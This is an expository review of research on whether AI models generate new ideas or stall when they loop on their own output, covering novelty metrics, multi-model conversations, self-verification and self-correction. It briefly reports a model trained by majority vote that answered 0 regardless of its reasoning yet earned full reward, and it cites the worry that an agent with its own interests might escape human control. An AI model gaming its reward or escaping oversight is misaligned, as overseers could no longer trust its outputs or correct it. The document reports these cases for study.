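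The grading model also scored each proposal's originality from 1 to 5, but neither of the two main measures uses that score. In a separate, more direct test of novelty, twenty researchers compared anonymous pairs of solutions to problems from ICLR 2026, which the models could not have seen in training. Leaving out ties, they judged the model's solution more original than the published one in 65% of comparisons and better at solving the problem in 74%. They found no significant difference in feasibility. But their agreement on originality was weak, at 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Nobody built any of the models' proposed methods, so the researchers were comparing published methods that work with untested ones.

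The failures are more informative. One problem was how to speed up AI agents that carry out long series of steps. The published solution borrowed an idea from computer processors, which guess what comes next and start on it early. The models instead suggested storing earlier results and using faster code. Mishra and colleagues found that models did well within a familiar area but tended to miss analogies between distant ones. If that is right, the models' weakness was recombining existing ideas too little.

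### Functional and "ontological" creativity

Some critics would deny that an AI agent is creative even if its results were new in every sense so far. Franceschelli and Musolesi separate functionalist creativity, which an observer can judge from the output alone, from ontological creativity, which depends on how and why the output came about. They grant agents the functional kind in its combinational and exploratory forms, but find three things missing for the ontological kind:

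- Intrinsic motivation: agents work on problems that others give them, and do not pursue a question because it interests them.
- Continual learning: what happens in one task leaves no trace in the weights, so past experience does not shape later work.
- Intentionality: an agent's final answer is the last output of a program, and Franceschelli and Musolesi do not regard it as the deliberate act of someone with a personality and a history.

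A lack of ontological creativity doesn't mean an agent will stall, because a theorem is true whether or not its author cared about it. Two of the gaps do have practical consequences. Someone has to keep supplying problems to an agent that never chooses its own, and an agent can't build on what it learns if it can't retain it. Both are engineering limits that may change, and a model that edits its own weights, like the one in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, already narrows the second. The third gap, which Franceschelli and Musolesi connect with consciousness, bears more on who deserves credit than on what an agent can find.

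They also doubt that closing every gap would be wise. Agents that produce more original work could complement human researchers instead of imitating them, but an agent with its own interests might pursue something useless or escape human control.

Their claim that agents can't yet reach transformational creativity rests mostly on how language models work. A model samples from a probability distribution learned from human text, so they argue that even a tool it invents stays within the existing space. But Boden's answer that a process with fixed rules can change other rules applies here as well. They also admit that nobody has a good general test for transformation, and suggest that we may recognize it only when an agent does something like inventing a new geometry.

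In their survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) likewise find transformational creativity "still elusive". They assign methods to Boden's types of creativity by how the methods work, and describe the assignments as conceptual. Their verdict is therefore an informed opinion about the methods, not a measurement of their output.

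### What the common measures can detect

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It can detect when a model starts repeating itself word for word, but it can't distinguish a new idea from a paraphrase. For example, inserting "not" into a theorem changes only a few characters but reverses its meaning. Translating the theorem into French changes nearly every word without adding a new idea.

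A related measure counts n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that don't occur in a reference collection. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with 8,618 annotations by expert writers. The writers were more likely to consider an expression creative if its word sequences were rarer, but they considered only about 9% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty creative.

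Embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes methods that rate an idea as novel if few other ideas have similar embeddings. These methods detect a change of subject, but they do poorly with a true claim and its denial, which have similar embeddings. They can also rate nonsense as novel because its embedding is far from all the others.

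Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between topic and content in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. They had a model work one contribution from a known paper into each of 100 research proposals. Embedding search ranked the source paper first in only 7 cases, while keyword search did so in 74. The comparison is a little unfair to embeddings because the team deliberately chose sources that were only moderately similar to the original proposals.

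Experts can judge both meaning and value, but they judge novelty by whether an idea is new to them. Their findings also depend on what they are looking for. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents instead of just rating their novelty. The experts found that 24% paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without acknowledgement, which automatic plagiarism detectors had missed. Replacing the experts with a language model is cheaper, but *Deep Research* cites a study in which models' novelty ratings agreed with those of expert reviewers less than other people's ratings did.

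A literature search is the only one of these measures meant to test directly whether a result is new to the world. Many systems that generate research ideas run one automatically, and Liu and colleagues audited seven of these checks. They disguised 95 published papers as 380 new proposals, each sharing at most 2% of its six-word sequences with the original, and gave each check a small pool of papers that included the source. They then removed the source, which made the proposal new relative to the pool. They also tested 400 AI-generated ideas, each containing at least one contribution that researchers later published. A good check would reject only the disguised copies whose source was in the pool. The table gives results for five of the seven checks and for ClaimNov, the team's own alternative.

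| Check | Disguised copies rejected, of 380 | Still rejected without the source | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC, which compares wording | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

ResearchAgent's check caught most of the copies because it rejected nearly everything. ARC's check was too lenient and missed more than three quarters of them. An AI research system that used ResearchAgent's check would throw away almost all its good ideas, and its designers might conclude that the model had run out of them.

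ClaimNov splits a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier work. This suits research better than judging the whole proposal at once, since most good papers contain some old material. ClaimNov kept 91 of the 100 proposals with a borrowed contribution, while CoI-Agent kept 76. But the test was easier than real use because the pools held at most 400 papers, all the proposals were about AI, and the model that wrote them also judged them.

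A literature search can find an earlier version of a result, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the result is new. The search also doesn't show whether the model derived the result, because the source may be in training data that nobody outside the company can search. A proof checker such as Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its axioms, but it doesn't check whether anyone has proved the theorem before.

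## What happens when models keep reading their own output

The most direct evidence for a stall comes from experiments in which models keep reading and extending their own text while their weights stay fixed. In the longest, Kong and colleagues had groups of models exchange messages for a thousand rounds. In shorter experiments, models revised their own answers, paraphrased their own sentences or debated copies of themselves.

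### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong and colleagues put three copies of the same model into a shared conversation. They told each copy, "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules", and that it could take any action it wanted, alone or with others. They gave it no topic, task or reward. In each round the copies wrote in random order, up to 200 tokens at a time, and reacted to one another's messages. Each copy could read the latest rounds and older passages retrieved by a search program. A referee model routed messages between the copies, but they never saw its output. The team ran this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for 15 runs in total.

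To follow the content, the team computed an embedding for the text of every ten rounds and compared it with the embedding of the first ten. If e₁ is the embedding of the opening and eₜ that of a later stretch, the distance between them is

1 − cos(e₁, eₜ)

This distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 1 when the texts are unrelated. As a check, two other models rated 200 pairs of passages for similarity in meaning, without seeing the distances. Their ratings fell as the distance rose, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72.

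The conversations drifted away from their opening early on and then leveled off, with an average distance of 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. In the second half of the runs, the distance grew by only about 0.001 per hundred rounds. But the models kept introducing new words, at a rate of 0.7 per hundred in the last 200 rounds, twice what random draws with the same word frequencies would give. Kong and colleagues call this pattern semantic collapse.

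The name suggests a shrinking range of subjects, but the figure of 0.192 doesn't measure that, because a conversation could stay at that distance from its opening and still visit many subjects. Two other measures test for narrowing more directly. The first estimates how many distinct meanings a sample of ten short passages contains, and it fell from about 7.2 in the first third of the messages to 7.0 in the last third. The second uses a topic model, an algorithm that sorts texts by which words tend to occur together. By this measure, a ten-round stretch covered the equivalent of 2.4 topics in the first hundred rounds and 1.6 in the last hundred. The conversations did narrow, but they were narrow to begin with, and the change was slight by the first measure.

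Later text also became easier to derive from what came before. Given the preceding transcript, an ordinary file-compression program shrank late passages more than early ones. The conversation's own transcript helped compression more than one from another run, and this advantage grew as the conversation went on.

### The comparison with Reddit

Kong and colleagues took six open-ended questions from Reddit and had groups of three models discuss them at the same length as the human threads. The human threads were on average 0.507 from their openings, compared with 0.367 for the models' conversations. These distances aren't comparable with the 0.192 above, because the passages are much shorter and short passages tend to differ more. The human threads also had many more contributors, but adjusting for this only reduced the gap from 0.140 to 0.126.

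A larger comparison of 2,000 threads suggests a different reading of the result. The second Reddit comment was already at a distance of 0.690 from the first, compared with 0.283 for the second message from a model. By message 92, the distances from the first message were 0.748 and 0.458. The gap was there by the second message and then narrowed, because the models moved further from their openings after that point than the Reddit users did. People who comment on a Reddit question often answer the question instead of developing the previous comment, and they bring different experiences to it.

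The comparison shows that a crowd of people is more varied than three copies of a model. It is weaker evidence that people keep exploring after models stop, although in the six matched discussions, the variety within each stretch of text rose slightly over time for people and fell slightly for models. The Reddit users were also not in a closed loop, since they could look things up and draw on what happened to them that day.

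### Thirteen attempts to widen the conversation

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of change, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. The simplest was temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favors likely tokens when it samples. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "that" had 0.08. At temperature 2, these become 0.35 and 0.15. At temperature 0, the program always picks "all". A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and at temperature 2 they together gain so much probability that the text often breaks down into fragments.

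Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary 36-fold in Phi-4 and 21-fold in GPT-4-mini, but the average distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02 in Phi-4 and from 0.11 to 0.03 in GPT-4-mini. This is probably because the opening was already gibberish at temperature 2, and different pages of gibberish have very similar embeddings. Moderate temperatures generally produced the most movement within a run.

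Reinforcement learning failed differently. The team trained a small model, Qwen-7B, with a reward for moving away from what the conversation had already covered. The model moved far from the opening almost at once, but it did so by writing nonsense. One run repeated "next step" in English and Chinese, mixed with scraps of code. The three runs also grew further apart because each repeated different nonsense, which the distance measure counted as diversity.

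Other changes included longer replies, no long-term memory, larger groups, models with weaker safety training, and different software to run the conversation. The table shows some of the results. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.

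| Change | Model | Effect on average distance from the opening | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different conversation software (AutoGen) | Phi-4 | +0.200 | 0.06 |
| Instruction not to repeat earlier themes | GPT-4-mini | +0.089 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated text every 30 rounds | GPT-4-mini | +0.052 | 0.26 |
| Three different models in one conversation | Mixed | −0.011 | 0.65 |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | Llama 3 8B | −0.034 | 0.18 |
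| Personas based on well-known scholars | GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.069 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | Phi-4 | −0.145 | 0.006 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that nothing they tried reliably restored broad and coherent exploration. That is a fair summary, but with three runs per condition the experiment could easily miss a substantial improvement. The instruction against repetition raised the average distance in all four models that received it. In GPT-4-mini, the average rose by about three quarters from a baseline of only about 0.12, yet the result was far from statistically significant. A larger experiment might show that some of these changes help.

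Every 30 rounds, the team added passages on unrelated subjects to the models' prompts. This was the only change that kept feeding new material into the loop, so it is the most relevant to the claim that lasting progress needs fresh input. The passages shifted the conversation for a while but had no lasting effect on its direction. This counts against the simple view that any fresh input ends a stall.

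The test was narrow, though. It used only GPT-4-mini, and the passages never entered the models' long-term memory, so they were unlikely to have a lasting effect. The estimated gain of 0.052 has a standard error of 0.042, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to double the distance. The passages were also unrelated to the conversation. The experiment did not try a measurement that contradicted the models' earlier output, which would have given the models grounds to change direction.

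### Why the conversations settle

Conversations between language models may stay narrow because the models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. Kong and colleagues tested this by adjusting the internal signals of Llama 3 8B, which cut its measured tendency to agree by 58%. The adjusted model began its answer with "No" when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, but its conversations stayed as narrow as before. A single copy running alone also drifted a little and then leveled off, so the effect doesn't depend on group dynamics either.

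The team's own proposed explanation is a feedback effect within the transcript. Language models contain attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Some of them, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current token and make whatever came next more likely. If "shared" has usually been followed by "journey" in a conversation, these heads make "journey" more likely the next time "shared" appears. The phrase then becomes more common, which strengthens the pattern. When the team replayed transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 such cases, the usual continuation was the model's top prediction in 61% of them.

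Rare words also tended to disappear. After 200 rounds, 92% of the words most common early on were still in use, compared with 17% of the rarest. Some of this would happen in any long text, since a word used once near the start may never come up again. The evidence from induction heads is more specific, but it comes from one small, older model, and it doesn't show that weakening these heads would make the conversation more varied.

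### Revising an answer ten times

DeVilling studied a loop with more definite tasks, in which three small models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each worked on problems in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. After the first round, each model received its previous answer and an instruction to improve or correct it. Half of the 144 ten-round sequences included a single outside check at the third round, such as doing a calculation or verifying a fact.

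Without a check, the models changed their text less and less. The normalized edit distance between successive versions, which is roughly the proportion of the text that changed, fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. The drop was largest for Claude 3 Haiku, at 84%, and smallest for Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 37%. In the sequences with a check, the distance rose by 28%, from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after it.

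The rebound is weak evidence that the check helped. Edit distance rises whenever a model inserts text, useful or not. A model that has just received the result of a calculation will probably write it into its answer, and this alone would produce a rebound. An irrelevant sentence of the same length might also have produced one. Testing this would require a third group of sequences that received such a sentence in place of the check.

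The decline without a check is also hard to interpret, because settling on an answer can be correct behavior. Once a model has the right answer to an arithmetic problem, it should keep it. DeVilling's instructions also told the models not to add new information except at the checking step, so he had partly requested the decline. And many sequences didn't really settle. Only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences met his main criterion for settling, a three-round average below 0.05.

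His accuracy results are more informative. On arithmetic and coding, where answers can be right or wrong, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly over the rounds. Wrong answers remained even as the wording around them stabilized, so the models weren't simply converging on the truth. The models did stall, but they were small and working under a restrictive instruction.

### Paraphrases that alternate

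Repeated paraphrasing shows more clearly how such a loop behaves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, took 1,000 English sentences and had models from 2024 and earlier paraphrase each one 15 times in a row, always starting from the latest version. The models ended up alternating between two wordings, even though a sentence can have a huge number of paraphrases. In one example, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" against a majority of senators in one version, "acts as a protection" in the next, and then "serves as a safeguard" again.

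To measure this, the team compared each version with the one two steps before it. A score of 1 means the two were identical every time. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. Translating a text back and forth, polishing it or making it clearer produced similar cycles.

A cycle of two makes sense for this task because if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. When a model has to reword B, A will often be its most probable alternative. When Wang and colleagues also showed the models the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three. In both cases the text keeps changing, so these loops don't reach the fixed point that DeVilling predicted.

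The cycles persisted even when the prompt was switched at random among four options or the task rotated among four different models. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. However, the procedure encouraged repetition, because in each round the program generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one. Picking one at random instead weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning.

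These cycles show that a model can have an enormous number of acceptable options and still return to the same few, because it keeps choosing the most probable ones. They aren't evidence that models run out of ideas, since a paraphrase isn't supposed to add anything.

### Where conversations between models end up

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state that a process keeps settling into. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, in which one participant supported a statement and the other opposed it. When both were copies of the same model, the debates started out alike but ended in a region of embedding space typical of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

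Pairing two different models reduced the distance between their usual endpoints by 24% on average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano moved 68% closer together, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash didn't move closer at all. Claude Haiku changed least and drew its partners towards its own habits, especially commenting on the conversation itself.

These endpoints mostly reflect style. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding for each topic before comparing the models, which removes much of what the debates were about. They also took the final turn as the endpoint, and 20 turns are too few to show that a debate has run out of arguments. But the models also remained identifiable in the long conversations studied by Kong and colleagues. A program trained on shorter conversations was 97% accurate at identifying which of the five models had written a round, and it did no worse near the end.

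The best-known attractor appeared in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with hardly any words. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the other's tendencies. If every reply made a trait 5% stronger, it would be more than four times as strong after 30 replies. This would be a chain reaction like Turing's, but it would amplify a mannerism instead of producing ideas.

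Informal experiments suggest that a topic alone doesn't prevent such habits. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that started out discussing climbing ended up in a repetitive loop. When an added instruction ruled out the model's usual habits, the copies stayed on climbing but discussed it like engineers tracing a fault.

### Loops without a goal

The main objection to this evidence is that most of these loops had no goal. Without one, nothing favors new ideas over repetition, and nothing in the conversation can turn out to be wrong. The models' drift may only reflect this lack of a goal. Kong and colleagues say they did not test whether such systems can produce new knowledge.

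Their distance measure would also be a poor guide to progress in a loop that did have a goal. A mathematician who spends a year on one theorem keeps writing about the same subject. The output of Lovelace's program for the Bernoulli numbers would probably score close to zero because its pages of fractions look so similar, even though every number is new and correct.

One of the 13 changes came closer to setting a goal by asking the three copies to brainstorm research ideas. One was to propose ideas, one to criticize them and one to keep different lines of thought going. The average distance from the opening fell in all four models, significantly in GPT-5.6 Luna and Phi-4. This may mean that the brainstorming made no progress, but a conversation that stays on AI research will naturally stray less than one with no subject. Distance alone can't distinguish these explanations, and counting the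 new, workable ideas would have been a better test.

The loop did not improve accuracy on DeVilling's arithmetic and coding problems, which had right answers. But the best solver in Mishra and colleagues' closed loop produced acceptable proposals for most of its research problems, which were much harder. Neither result shows what happens over hundreds of rounds with a strong model and a difficult goal.

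The objection is less helpful to anyone who wants a model to run a science by itself. A loop can have a goal and still be closed, because the goal can be part of the starting prompt, but a person has usually chosen that goal. Once the model reaches it or gives up, the model has to find another, which puts it in much the same position as the models in the infinite space.

A better test would run a model in a closed loop on hard problems whose answers only the experimenters know, and measure its accuracy after 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds. Comparison runs could add either irrelevant text or a useful check at the same intervals. If accuracy kept rising while the range of subjects stayed narrow, semantic collapse would not be an obstacle to that kind of work. If accuracy leveled off and only the useful check raised it again, the evidence for a stall would be much stronger than it is now.

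## Whether a model can judge and improve its own answers

A language model that has a goal but no outside check must tell its good answers from its bad ones by itself. If it can do this better than chance, it can improve by writing many answers, keeping the ones it judges correct, and either returning the best or training on them. If it can't, extra attempts won't help, because it is as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one.

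A model might be able to improve its own answers because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with the factors of RSA-260. The model might recognize right answers that it rarely produces.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask how self-improvement could work when the data-processing inequality rules out new information. They propose that a model has "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. They use the term sharpening for any process that shifts a model's probability towards answers the model rates highly. The rating may be a score the model gives when asked or the probability it assigns to the whole answer.

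A model's own probabilities can help judge its answers, even though it already writes according to them, because it picks one token at a time and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. After "A", four continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. After "B", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A program that always takes the most likely token will start with "A" and miss the most likely answer. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so computer scientists expect no fast method to work every time.

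A practical substitute is to draw *N* answers and keep the one with the highest rating. Huang and colleagues tried this with *N* = 50 on six tasks and seven models, rating each answer by the probability the model gave it. This was often more accurate than always choosing the most likely next token. Training some of the models on the answers they kept also improved accuracy, so a model can learn to get some of the benefit of fifty attempts in a single attempt.

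Training can also use the rating as a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If P(y) is the original probability of answer y and r(y) is its rating, the best new model gives y a probability proportional to

P(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. When the rating is the logarithm of P(y), this becomes P(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. That is the effect of lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. With β = 1, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely.

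Sharpening favors the answers a model rates highly, whether or not they are true, so it improves accuracy only where those ratings correlate with correctness. The correct answer also has to appear among the samples, and a model that produces it once in a million attempts will almost never produce it in fifty.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well a model's ratings track correctness. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of model f. The model rates its own answers, and each answer gets a weight w, such as 1 if the model accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the original probabilities by these weights, and rescaling them for each question, gives a reweighted model f_w. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy this gains:

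gap(f) = J(f_w) − J(f)

A positive gap means the model's judgement is useful, and a negative one means it tends to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. Measuring the gap involves no training, which helps separate judgement from other effects. Some of Song and colleagues' models gained extra accuracy after training only because they had learned to put answers in the required format.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain still possible.

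### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a model answers a large set of questions. On half of them, it is right 60% of the time, and when it checks its answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. On the other half, where it has misconceptions, it is right 40% of the time and accepts 50% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The model now answers every question many times and trains until its output matches the answers it accepts. Of every 100 answers to a question in the first half, 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and the model accepts 54 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy there rises to 54/66, or 81.8%. In the second half, it accepts 20 right answers and 48 wrong ones per 100, so its accuracy falls to 20/68, or 29.4%. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 55.6%.

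If the acceptance rates stay the same, each further round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.3 = 3 in the first half and by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in the second.

| Rounds of training | First half right | Second half right | Overall accuracy | Answers the model accepts | Questions with a right answer in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 67% | 99% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 29.4% | 55.6% | 75% | 97% |
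| 2 | 93.1% | 20.7% | 56.9% | 80% | 92% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 14.0% | 55.8% | 82% | 85% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50.0% | 85% | 50% |

The gap is 5.6 points at first, then 1.3, then −1.1. By the second round the first half has little left to gain, while the second half keeps getting worse. In the limit the model is no more accurate than when it started, but it gives the same answers every time, the ones it judges to be correct. The share of answers it accepts keeps rising, so by its own judgments it seems to improve steadily.

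The last column shows the loss of variety. At the start, eight attempts include at least one right answer for 99% of the questions. In the limit, that falls to 50%, so the training has removed right answers that a better check could have picked out.

This model stops improving because it judges the second half less accurately than the first, not because it lacks information. If it had judged the second half as accurately as the first, the same procedure would have taken it towards 100% with no new input.

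### What happens with real models

Song and colleagues ran several rounds of this procedure on grade-school mathematics problems, using Qwen-1.5 models with between 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. As in the invented example, the 7-billion-weight model became more likely over the rounds to find a right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to find one in many attempts.

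Across several families of models, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, provided the model reasoned before giving a score. The smallest models gained nothing. So a bigger model gains more from checking its work, but it doesn't keep improving for more rounds than a smaller one.

Models can fail to improve their answers by checking them, even when the answers are easy to check in principle. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of four-by-four sudoku puzzles, and keeping only the answers it accepted raised this by 17 percentage points. The smaller models gained nothing because they couldn't carry out the check reliably. On trivia questions, even the largest model gained less than one point. Song and colleagues argue that this is because recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

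More recent work complicates the result for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models and found that the models could usually confirm a fact before they could recall it. Larger models show the same pattern with real facts that appear only moderately often in text. GPT-5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of NBA games from around 2013, but when shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

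If GPT-5.4 judged its own guesses as well as it judged the scores in the test, keeping only the guesses it accepted would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. It probably judges its own guesses less well, because the experimenters supplied the wrong scores in the test, whereas a model's own mistakes are answers it already rates as plausible. That may be why Song and colleagues, who used the models' own answers, found almost no gap.

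*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a nearly closed loop, giving them only a set of unanswered puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, trained on preferences between its own accepted and rejected solutions. Its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in one round, and the best settings reached 43.3% after two rounds and 44.1% after three. When the experimenters supplied the true answers in the second round, accuracy reached 53.2%.

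The 12-billion-weight version came much closer to its limit. It used its own feedback to revise its rejected solutions, and training on those revisions raised its score from 47.5% to 52.8%. One round with the true answers took it to 53.6%, so an answer key added very little for that model on those puzzles. But when the team trained the smaller model on a broad set of mathematics and science problems, many of them without a short answer to check, it gained only one to three points on most tests.

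Qi and colleagues also found that self-training hardly changed the model's chance of getting at least one right answer in 32 attempts. This fits the sharpening account, since the model became more likely to give answers it could already find but learned to solve few new problems.

### When wrong judgements cancel out

The worked example assumes that learning about one question never affects another. In a real network, every question in a training batch affects the same weights. A model trained on majority votes answers each question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) shows how much the shared weights matter in this method.

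Less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own label, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 of the questions examined, but the full update still moved the model towards the right answer on 82% of those 76. Wrong labels on unrelated questions moved the model in different directions, so their effects mostly canceled, while correct labels tended to move it in the same direction.

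The arithmetic is simple for purely random mistakes. If the true reward is *r*, either 0 or 1, and each reward has a probability ε of being flipped, the average reward is

(1 − ε)*r* + ε(1 − *r*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)*r*

The first ε is the same for every answer, so it cancels when training compares each answer with the average. With 30% of the labels wrong, the useful part of the update shrinks to 40% of its original size but points in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on real models. When they flipped the same share of labels using a single rule based on answer length, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

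A model can sometimes correct its answers to questions that it judges wrongly, because what it learns from other questions carries over. This goes beyond the simplest version of sharpening. This carryover doesn't help with a misconception that affects many questions in the same way, and training with true rewards still worked better in the experiments.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case of a shared mistake. A small Qwen model trained on science questions by majority vote ended up answering 0 to unrelated problems. On one problem, its written reasoning reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams, but it still gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer.

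### Asking for a second try

A model can also use its judgement without further training, by rereading an answer and correcting it. Early reports looked promising, but in 2023 *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and others, found that models of the time usually failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Their answers sometimes got worse, as the overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that correcting answers with the help of a search engine, the results of running a program or a person's comments doesn't show that a model can find its mistakes on its own.

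The 2023 title is too sweeping for more recent models. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their answers once. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic problems, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. It rose in many of the other tests, sometimes by more than 25 points.

Whether a second try pays off depends heavily on how good the first one was. If *a* is the initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

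(1 − *a*)R − *a*H

Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers to the reading questions and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by about one percentage point, because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time has to correct its wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it changes right ones to wrong ones to break even.

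Llama 3.1 8B's gain on the arithmetic problems, from 17% to 43%, was among the largest, but the model normally scores far above 17% on them, so the second try may mostly have fixed unfinished or badly formatted answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained for long reasoning, gained nothing on the same problems, but about half of its first attempts had hit a length limit before it finished reasoning.

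Zhang also trained a separate program to decide whether a model's first answer was worth revising. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising only the answers the program selected raised it to 86%. This suggests that a model's output contains clues to its mistakes that the model doesn't use. But the program learned to recognise those clues by training with correct answers, which are an outside judgement.

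### Reflection on an open-ended task

Problems with one right answer may give a misleading impression of how models handle research, where many answers are acceptable and several rules apply at once. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions for a psychological test, or find existing ones, without copying any from the published tests. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

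On the first attempt, 23% of the answers followed the rules. The models then wrote about what had gone wrong and tried again, which raised the total to 44%. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a famous riddle about lily pads after wrongly reasoning that it was not in the tests, then chose it again on the second attempt with the same justification.

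A few types of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a figure of about 75%, so the 85% is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Simply asking for replacements did about as well as two of the three forms of self-criticism, so much of the gain probably came from trying again. A program also showed the models which questions had failed and kept the successful ones, so their scores could not fall. Models trained for long reasoning, such as o3, gained no more than the others.

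### When the feedback is good

If poor judgement were the only problem, good feedback from outside should solve it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction* with five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared its attempt with the correct answer, and with a full solution where one existed, and explained the mistake. A filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The model could try up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and feedback in its context.

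Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then leveled off. Jiang and colleagues estimated how well each model would do if it fully used all the sound feedback. Even the best models fell 15–25% short of that estimate on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, and they fell 3–8% short on graduate-level science questions. On multiplication under unfamiliar rules, no model scored above 20%.

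Llama 4 Maverick reached 73% on AIME when the feedback included detailed explanations, about 27 points more than when the feedback only marked its answer wrong. An outside check can therefore help a model much more if it shows where the mistake is.

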